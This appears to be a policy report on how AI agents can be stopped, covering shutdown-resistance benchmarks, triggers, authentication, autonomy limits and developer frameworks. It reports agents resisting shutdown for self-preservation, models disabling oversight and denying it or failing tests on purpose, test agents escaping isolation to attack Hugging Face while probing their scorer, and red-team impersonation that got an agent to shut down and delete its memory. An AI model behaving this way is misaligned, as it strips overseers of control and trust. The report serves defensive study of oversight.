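When models failed to stop on the benchmark tasks, they usually issued the next command without objecting. Explicit refusals and postponements made up only 17% of the failures on one benchmark and 29% on the other. An operator should therefore watch the agent's actions, because waiting for it to object would miss most of the cases in which it disobeys.

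Biyani and colleagues also had two other AI models judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The benchmark transcripts scored at least 0.95 out of 1, while the developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81). This makes it harder to attribute the low failure rates in developer sessions to models behaving well because they recognised they were being tested, although the judges were not the models under test.

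*SurvAIval* (2026) suggests that agents resist for several reasons. In runs that showed self-preservation, agents most often cited what would happen to themselves (37%), followed by the task (30%) and concern for other people (19%). When someone told a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted 10% of the time. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a different scenario, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

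An agent that objects when a stop would delete a clinic's only notes may be right, because the deletion could not be undone. Its resistance is a failure to obey, but it is also a sign that the stop is badly designed.

### Why the figures differ so much

The results of the three studies can't be meaningfully averaged because each study counted something different. Schlatter and colleagues counted models that got around a shutdown they had been warned about, Chen and colleagues counted harmful acts of many kinds, and Biyani and colleagues counted any failure to stop, including accidental ones.

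Instructions seem to explain more of the variation than any fixed tendency in the models. GPT-5 went from resisting in most runs to resisting in none when a user's message told it to allow the shutdown. The high figures from 2025 are therefore poor evidence that models were determined to survive, but they do suggest that a model with a task to finish may treat an unclear instruction to stop as an obstacle. That is still a problem for operators, because someone who discovers a fault with 130 seconds to spare is unlikely to word the instruction perfectly.

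The lower figures from 2026 also have limits. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and recorded a single exchange, so a response that counted as stopping does not prove that a running program would have ended. Their tests covered only software work and only goals that someone had given the model. The tests also could not detect an agent that prevented its operator from asking it to stop.

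### What this means for a rule that relies on the agent

Small failure rates add up when a company has to stop many agents, such as the 40 in the earlier example. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the order 0.3% of the time on Terminal-Bench. At that rate, all 40 agents would stop about 89% of the time if their failures were independent. At Kimi K3's rate of 3.9%, all 40 would stop only about 20% of the time. Copies of one model may well fail together, in which case all 40 would stop more often, but each failure would leave many more agents running.

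These averages may also be too favourable for the cases where stopping matters most. In the Off-Switch Game, an agent that is wrongly certain its work is correct has little reason to defer. A rule that relies on the agent to decide when to stop is weaker still, because an agent that has not noticed its mistake has no reason to stop.

Perez finds engineering progress on shutdown resistance but no robust solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. A requirement to stop should therefore count as met only if the mechanism works when the agent ignores the instruction. Operators could test this with an agent programmed to keep issuing commands after being told to stop. They should also calculate the recovery margin using the time the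 external mechanism takes to block the agent. If that takes ten seconds, the stopping time is ten seconds, even if a cooperative agent would stop in two.

A cooperative agent is still useful after the harness has blocked its tools. It can list unfinished payments or warn that deleting its memory would destroy a clinic's only notes, but it cannot delay the stop.

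## Who or what should trigger the stop?

A control outside the agent, such as a block in its harness, still needs someone or something to trigger it. That could be a software rule, the operator's staff, a bystander, an outsider the agent is harming, or a government.

Perez divides the choice into four questions. The right-hand column applies them to the payment agent.

| Question | Possible answers for the payment agent |
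|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | One payment, the agent's access to the bank, or the whole program |
| Who may stop it? | The employee on duty, the bank, or a supplier who notices a duplicate payment |
| On what evidence? | A proven forgery, a payment above a limit, or a suspicion |
| Whose knowledge counts? | The bank acts on the supplier's phone call, or waits for the company to confirm it |

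The supplier may be the first to notice a problem, while the company has the authority to stop the agent and the bank has the quickest way to do it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that lawmakers want kill switches but haven't settled who would use them, what they would shut off, or when.

### Speed, knowledge, incentives and misuse

| Trigger | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Main risk |
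|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rule | Seconds or less | Only what its sensors or logs record | Whoever sets the limit may prefer a loose one | False readings, and attackers who learn the rule |
| Operator | Minutes | Understands the task and can investigate | Loses money by stopping | Waiting too long |
| Bystander or affected outsider | Seconds with a button, otherwise hours or days | Sees the harm but often not its cause | Wants the harm to end, and rarely pays for the stop | Pranks, sabotage and impostors |
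| Government | Hours to days | Relies largely on companies' reports | Public safety, mixed with politics | Orders that are too broad or poorly explained |

Some triggers are too slow for some dangers. In the backup example, a stop by the person on duty left a margin of 130 seconds. If the agent worked four times as fast, that person would be 95 seconds too late, but an automatic stop would still leave a margin of 25 seconds. A government would be too slow at either speed, because governments can deal only with dangers that last for hours or longer, such as a model that criminals could misuse for months.

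Governments also differ in how quickly they act on the same facts. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th, the European regulator on the 12th and the US regulator on the 13th. The US regulator had certified the aircraft and, as Perez notes, was the last of the main aviation authorities to act. This is a reason not to give the power to stop a system only to the body that approved it, although one case cannot show that the earlier approval made the US regulator slower.

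### Why people leave stops unused

Some of the riders who passed the man trapped in the escalator near Boston in February 2026 tried to help. Two pulled at him briefly before moving on, and someone called for help after about twenty minutes. But nobody pressed the stop button until a transit employee arrived. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, but telling people about a button takes little effort.

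Some operators have preferred to keep their stop buttons inconspicuous. Washington's transit authority feared that pranksters would use them to make riders fall, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. The fear has some basis. Perez cites a British train company that counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay. That is about 19 minutes each, which is a small delay to accept for an alarm that might save a life.

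Training and clear rules do not solve the problem either. When an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high, which pilots call an unstable approach, the rules require the crew to abandon the landing and climb away to try again. Crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. The other crews have the skill, authority and controls to stop, but they probably continue because they expect to land safely, and they usually do. Someone who has seen fifty harmless alerts from an AI agent has a similar reason to ignore the next one. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

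People supervising a machine are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when it is wrong. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, leads them to override a machine that is right. Their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them, as overseers of a reliable agent do. Perez notes that in experiments where AI models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded as much because the overseers became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful.

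The person on duty may also have little to gain from stopping. Everyone sees the delay if an employee halts the payment agent over a genuine invoice, but if the halt prevents a fraud, nobody may ever know how large it would have been. Companies can reduce this pressure by promising not to punish people for mistaken stops made in good faith. Otherwise the employee may become what legal scholars call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they cannot control.

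### What automatic triggers get wrong

Software can check the thousandth payment as thoroughly as the first, and it can act without waiting for a person. On some aircraft, flight-control software can already override the crew. But an automatic trigger responds to a measurement, and the measurement can be wrong. On two 737 MAX flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The crews tried to counteract it, but both aircraft crashed.

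A correct measurement can have several explanations. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. An automatic shutdown at the same pressure would not have required anyone to identify the cause, but it might have stopped the plant whenever the water problem came back. Managers would then have been tempted to raise the pressure limit or disconnect the trigger.

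AI companies face the same trade-off. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and did so more widely for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers still miss some dangerous requests, and users can trick them with unusual prompts.

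A false alarm from these classifiers does fairly little harm because it blocks one request, which then goes to a less capable model. If the same false alarm shut down a hospital's scheduling agent, it could harm patients. Automatic triggers are therefore easiest to justify when the stop is narrow and something else can take over the work.

People can also manipulate an automatic trigger. An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, as with the five transfers of $4,800 that each avoided a $5,000 threshold. An attacker can instead set off the trigger on purpose. If the payment agent halts whenever it receives three suspected forgeries in an hour, anyone who emails it three suspicious invoices an hour can keep the company from paying its suppliers.

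The agent may corrupt the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, or disabled their oversight and then denied doing so. The trigger should therefore rely on the bank's records, as should the final check after a stop.

### Checking who gave the order

An agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents that had email accounts, file storage, access to the messaging service Discord, and the ability to run commands.

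One agent, called Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and made requests that only the owner should make. Ash refused in the channel where it had already been talking with this researcher, because it detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name without further checks.

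The false Chris told Ash to shut down, delete the files holding its memory and settings, and give someone else administrative access. The paper's summary lists all three as successful, although the screenshot of the shutdown shows Ash only preparing for it. Losing the files is arguably worse than the shutdown, since an owner can restart an agent but may have no copy of its memory.

People could manipulate Ash even without pretending to be its owner. Ash had published several researchers' names without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users. Its real owner reversed this with one message. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher added a "security test day" to the document, and Ash then tried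 to get other agents to shut down. A false stop order can therefore come from another agent as well as from a person.

These are selected cases, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, but this would help only on Discord. A digital signature could also be used on other platforms. The operator signs the stop order with a secret key, and software checks that the signature was made with that key.

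Signatures also make genuine orders more effective, as Fable 5's results in the ShutdownMod tests showed. But a model should not make the final decision on whether an order is valid. Perez argues that the check should run independently of the agent, and that the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order applies to it. The check should also confirm that the sender is allowed to stop the system in question. An employee with a genuine key might be allowed to pause the payment agent but not the company's fraud detection.

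Requiring authentication delays a stop, and the person who sees the danger may not have credentials. Software can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but waiting three minutes for a second manager's approval would exceed the 130-second margin in the backup example. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. Equipment that an agent controls should therefore have a manual control that anyone present can use.

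A framework can accept some stop requests on little proof and still require strict authentication for others, if the proof required depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. A supplier with a plausible complaint could be allowed to pause one payment for an hour, because a mistake would do little harm. Shutting down the whole system, deleting its memory or restarting it should require verified authority.

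### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400. Perez settled the models' disagreements by personal review or by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

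In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, lawsuit or software fix did not count as a stop, and neither did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

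Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops, for example by withdrawing a product. Government agencies and executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32, or 13%. This low share is weak evidence against automatic triggers, because a trigger that works in time may leave no harm to report.

Perez also examined the 972 incidents without a stop and found that one had been possible, at least in principle, in all of them. In 340, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In 506, the technical means existed but, for legal or institutional reasons, nobody had the authority or duty to use them. American courts, for instance, kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending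 it. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

The results varied with the system's autonomy. The table combines Perez's totals and percentages. "Agentic" systems here include driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
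| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped, even after Perez accounted for the type of harm. The data do not show why. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may pose greater risks. Perez found only two cases of deliberate resistance. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

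In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a stop was available. A law that only required companies to build stops would not have helped in those cases. But 47 may be too high, because the two models often gave different classifications, one rating a stop as available and the other as merely possible, and Perez's rules put unresolved cases in the "available" group.

The study has other weaknesses:

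- The database contains only reported incidents, and deepfakes and other public harms are more likely to reach it than quiet failures.
- The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, five needed correction.
- Only six of the 30 agentic incidents with missing technology involved software agents. Vehicles and robots made up 23, so the study says little about systems like the payment agent.

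The finding that authority was usually missing also depends heavily on how one type of harm is classified. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited that instruction in 249 of the 506 cases classified as legal gaps. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. The overall rate of incidents without a stop is more reliable. It was 83% among the 677 incidents that the two models classified identically.

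### June 2026: a government orders a stop

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The government has not published the directive, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

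The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration.

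The dispute involved all four of Perez's questions. The government wanted to stop foreign users, but Anthropic could comply only by stopping everyone. The two sides disagreed about what evidence justified a stop and who should judge it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that a general standard of recalling models over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases.

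Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the government published no evidence against it, and Anthropic reports that the government's testers judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong. No one identified an attack under way whose effects would soon be irreversible. The government could still argue that it should act before an attack begins, since nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. That would be a good reason to stop a model that gave attackers a new ability, but on the public evidence, this bypass didn't give them one.

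On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The restart followed a specific repair that government researchers had tested. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

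Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted the process to become normal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to similar government control over access to its GPT-5.6 model because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a broader criticism by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

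Broad emergency orders have caused similar disputes in other industries. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so the costs lasted longer than the halt.

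### July 2026: the target stops an attack

The July intrusion began while OpenAI was internally testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the test's roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

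An automatic trigger on that shared store might have caught the problem early. Any change to it was a clear violation, so software could have paused the test without interpreting the messages. A trigger based on the agents' test scores would have been much less reliable, because the agents were trying to evade the automated scorer. Perez recounts that outside investigators concluded the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

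Hugging Face's security team, which had its own AI agents, did not need to know who was behind the intrusion to stop it. Unauthorised activity on the company's systems was enough evidence, and the team could block it without permission. Unlike the riders at the escalator, the team was also responsible for responding and had the tools to do so.

But Hugging Face could protect only itself in the four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. An outsider's knowledge is of limited use unless it reaches someone who can stop the system itself.

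California faced a similar gap between noticing a danger and having the power to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, it required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. AI developers could have a comparable duty to outsiders. A company under attack would send every major developer the times of the intrusion and the network addresses involved, even if it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Each developer would have to compare these details with its own agents' activity within, say, an hour.

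## How much autonomy should an agent have if stopping it is slow or uncertain?

If a company cannot stop an agent quickly, it can give the agent less to do. An agent's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without human approval. This range should shrink as people become less able to stop the agent and repair its mistakes.

With the file agent, someone has 15 minutes to notice a wrong deletion and start restoring the file. During the day, staff need 10 minutes for this, so the agent may delete files without asking. At night, the person on call needs 25 minutes, so the agent should lose its permission to delete files until morning, though it can still sort them into folders. If the storage service kept deleted files for two days instead of 30 minutes, the agent could safely keep deleting all night.

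If the stop might fail altogether, the company should give the agent no more money, data or access than the company can tolerate losing.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. At their sixth level, the computer chooses an action and tells a person in time for them to stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the user's role. The last column below adds what follows if the user is slow to respond.

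| Level | User's role | How the user can intervene | If the user is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent waits |
| 2 | Collaborator | Takes over the agent's work at any time | The agent continues its share of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Pauses the agent or asks for changes | The agent continues unless it has paused to ask |
| 4 | Approver | Approves specified actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Those actions wait, and the rest go ahead |
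| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off switch | Everything goes ahead |

At level 5, the off switch is the user's only control, so if it is slow or unreliable, the user has almost no control. Level 4 is safer only if someone has listed the right actions as requiring approval.

The scale for driving automation handles stopping better than Feng and colleagues' scale for agents. A level 3 car may rely on a driver to take over when asked, but a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. The agent scale has no such requirement, so an agent can reach the top level without any means of leaving its work in a safe state.

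Another scale, by Morris and colleagues, runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the scale links higher autonomy to more capable AI. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design choice, since a highly capable agent can still ask for permission before every action. Their approach is more useful for a rule on stopping, because an operator can quickly lower an agent's autonomy without changing the model.

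They also propose that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with particular tools in a particular setting. Adding a tool would require a new certificate. Losing a working shutdown mechanism would be an equally good reason to require one.

### Oversight must be faster than the harm

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies methods from older safety-critical industries to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. It lists dangerous conditions, four of which relate to autonomy, and what the company must do about each.

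| Dangerous condition | Response before any loss | Response after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Revoke the excess before the agent uses it | Return the agent to minimum permissions and repair what it changed |
| The agent is more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for | Improve the safeguards or narrow what the agent may do | Halt it, audit its actions, and restart only with proven safeguards |
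| The agent acts faster than people can detect and intervene | Slow it down or hold back its outputs | Halt it, audit its actions, and redesign the system |
| Nobody can safely roll back or shut down the system | Restore that ability before the agent takes another safety-relevant action | Shut it down or isolate it by other means, then redesign the system |

The third row rests on a rule that oversight must be faster than the agent's safety-relevant actions. In practice, this means people must be able to detect a bad action and intervene before it does harm, although the paper's wording compares a delay with a speed. In the company the paper models, human review comes about 30 minutes after an agent finishes a session. The monitor's risk score may arrive after someone has added the agent's code to the shared software. To comply, the company could keep the code out of the shared software until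 the score arrives.

The fourth row covers an agent that is moving a company's backups to a new server. Suppose it has erased the old copies and nobody has tested the new ones. The agent can help test them, but it should not touch the live database until someone has shown that the backups work. Stopping an agent can also be difficult for organisational reasons. If a hospital has no other way to schedule patients, its staff cannot safely switch off the scheduling agent.

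These rules come from reasoning about public documents, and nobody has tested them in a working company. The paper identifies a way they could fail. Over months, staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, while the amount of code to review grows. A level of autonomy that was safe at launch can become too high without anyone deciding to raise it, so someone needs the authority to lower it. The paper found that companies' published documents specify who may allow a model's internal use before a full audit, but not who may restrict that use afterwards.

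### Tools for limiting autonomy

The simplest measure is to give the agent only the permissions its task needs. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that must summarise the open issues in one software project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open.

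Approval suits irreversible actions, but it has to come before the agent acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that asking for consent at a checkpoint after a payment is too late. Spending and step limits instead restrict the total damage, even when each action looks harmless.

Setting permissions to expire helps prevent an agent from keeping access it no longer needs. An access token can remain valid after the agent has finished the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request that was valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and found that a user's old consent could remain exploitable after circumstances had changed. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time. Borrowed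 permissions would draw on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful ones would use it up faster.

Permissions can also expire after a set number of uses, so that the damage no longer depends on the agent's speed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes such a method. If the payment agent works twice as fast, it can make twice as many payments before a ten-minute permission expires, but a ten-payment permission still allows only ten. For long tasks, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends repeated short permissions, with a record of each renewal.

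An enforced delay puts a wait between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in batches called blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that cannot go through for 64 blocks. Its owner can revoke the agent's trading rights, but the order takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner sends the order at block 5, it is final at about block 25 and the trade fails. An order sent at block 50 is final at about block 70, which is too late to stop the trade.

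The owner therefore has only about 44 of the 64 blocks to notice the problem and act. The paper requires the delay to be longer than the revocation, with some room to spare. That room has to include the time people need to detect the fault and decide what to do, as in the formula for an agent's margin in seconds.

### A worked example

Suppose the payment agent also keeps a company's draft accounts, and the company sets three rules:

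- The agent may edit the drafts freely, because the software keeps every version and nothing else acts on them.
- Each payment waits for an hour in a queue that the agent cannot alter. It then goes to the bank unless the reviewer cancels it.
- The reviewer must check the queue and sign in every 20 minutes. If the reviewer misses a check, the agent loses its payment rights and the whole queue freezes.

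In the slowest normal case, the reviewer sees a payment after 20 minutes, decides in ten and cancels it in one. That takes 31 minutes and leaves 29 to spare.

| Time | What happens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | The reviewer checks the queue and signs in | Edit drafts and request payments |
| 10.05 | The agent requests a $4,000 payment, due to leave at 11.05 | Edit drafts and request payments |
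| 10.20 | The reviewer, called away at 10.10, misses a check | Edit drafts only |
| 11.05 | The payment's hour ends, but it stays in the frozen queue | Edit drafts only |
| 11.30 | The reviewer returns, finds that the invoice is forged and cancels the payment | Edit drafts only, until the reviewer has checked earlier payments |

Without the third rule, the $4,000 payment would have gone out 25 minutes before the reviewer returned. Blocking new requests would not have stopped it, because it was already waiting. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a travel business that pauses its agent after a $200 hotel payment gets no reply, but the payment may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later. The company therefore has to queue payments before they reach the bank or provider, while it can still freeze them.

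While the reviewer is present, a payment goes out if they don't respond. *Right to History* (2026) instead proposes treating an unanswered request as rejected once any time limit has passed, while letting the agent continue with other work. This is safer, but it requires someone to approve every payment.

The company also has to limit the agent's requests to the number the reviewer has time to check. If checking a payment takes three minutes and the reviewer can spend half of each hour on it, the agent should request no more than ten payments an hour. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, at most $50,000 would be waiting at once.

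An hour's delay rarely matters for an invoice due next month, but it would prevent the agent from buying a ticket for a train that leaves in 20 minutes. It could cause harm if the agent needed to block a stolen company card. Urgent actions like these need a quick human decision or a separate rule.

### Do the limits work in practice?

Frequent approvals slow the work and tire the reviewers. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests may have been sensible, but someone who nearly always says yes has little reason to look closely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests also lead people to grant lasting permission, which defeats the purpose of having permissions expire.

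Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo may not reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by a model from early 2025. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Saving a copy before an edit, so the agent doesn't have to ask, removed only one of these requests.

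It is better to limit how much each person has to review. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load and, when requests exceed it, slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. An enforced delay requires less work from reviewers than approval does, but a bad payment can go through if a tired reviewer does nothing.

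Small permitted steps can also add up to serious harm. In the worked example, the company might later have its payment software read suppliers' bank details from the drafts. The agent could then change an account number, an easily reversed edit, and request an ordinary-looking payment that is not easy to reverse. The company would have to remove bank details from what the agent may edit freely.

Controls can take an agent's earlier steps into account. Waghmare and Sufi identified the harmful action in 29 recorded attack runs. The simple rule would have required approval for 18 of these actions, while their system, which also checks whether the agent has already read data, would have required it for all 29. The other 11 depended on classifying a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out rather than as ordinary reading, so someone had to recognise that route in advance.

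Parkinson and colleagues would forbid an agent from having all three of the following in a single session: untrusted material, sensitive data, and a way to send information or make changes externally. An agent that had read sensitive data would still count as having it after the permission expired, because it might retain what it had read. They have not yet tested this design.

Agents working in a team can get around the limits on each one. Suppose one agent may read salary records but not send email. It asks a second agent, which may send email, to forward the records, and the second treats the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking, at each sensitive action, whether the responsible person has authorised it, and passing on less authority with each delegation. Parkinson and colleagues propose that sub-agents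 also inherit the session's history, so that splitting up a task would not evade the ban on combinations. Neither approach can control data once it reaches another company's agent, so the sender should treat that transfer as irreversible.

Feng and colleagues raise a different objection, that a person's involvement can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow. This is a reason to ask for fewer approvals, but it doesn't remove the need for spending limits or delays. They also suggest that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, but the July intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much that depends on the environment staying closed.

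### What deployed agents offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest survey of widely used agents, covers 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could stop an agent only by stopping all their agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment.

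Some of the most autonomous products gave users the fewest chances to intervene. Browser agents operated at autonomy levels 4 and 5, and two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved during a task. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, and an incoming email or a database change could start some of them without anyone present. Four browser agents asked for approval before high-risk steps such as payments, and three command-line agents asked before operations such as editing files.

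Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the controls, so a product without a documented stop may still have one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found a similar gap in 63 research papers and other public documents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, but only six explained where people could intervene, and only two explained how to recover from mistakes. The paper selected documents with plenty of technical detail, so uninformative sources probably don't explain the gap.

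A documented control may also fail to do what users expect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. Five could ask for approval before an action, and in all five, pausing one action could leave another running. If an agent tried to make a payment and send an email in the same step, the framework could hold the payment but send the email before the reviewer answered. Some actions also took effect after a user had cancelled the task or a time limit had passed.

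With live models, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. Khan prevented all the measured failures with a separate gate outside the framework, which added about a millisecond to each change. The gate works only if every action must pass through it.

### When restriction is enough

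Restricting an agent is enough when the operator knows which permissions create the danger, can remove them without the agent's cooperation, and can still correct mistakes in the remaining work. The absent reviewer is one such case. RiskGate likewise tightens an agent's limits before stopping it.

A stop is necessary when one of those conditions fails. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found, so narrowing its assigned permissions would not have been enough. Restricting an agent is also not enough once it has acted faster than its overseers could monitor and caused losses, because nobody knows what else it did while unmonitored, and letting it continue would add to what people have to check.

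If the shutdown mechanism has failed, the operator has to stop the agent some other way, such as revoking its credentials. The agent's behaviour under a restriction can also show that a stop is needed. If the payment agent repeats a request while the queue is frozen, the software can refuse again, but if the agent tries to reach the bank with another login, the restriction is no longer reliable and the operator should stop the agent.

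## What do AI companies' safety frameworks say about stopping?

An operator can halt its own agent, but the model's developer decides whether to finish training the model, release it, or withdraw it after release. The largest developers have published rules for these decisions. Most of the rules cover training and release, and few cover a model that is already running.

### The Seoul commitments

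At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

The companies promised to hold back dangerous models. CNBC misleadingly called this a "kill switch", though the companies had not promised to build a mechanism for halting a model in use. Each company set its own limits, and nobody outside it gained the power to enforce them.

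### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if effective computing power (which combines computing with the efficiency of training methods) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

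Even for these models, what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | What ends the delay |
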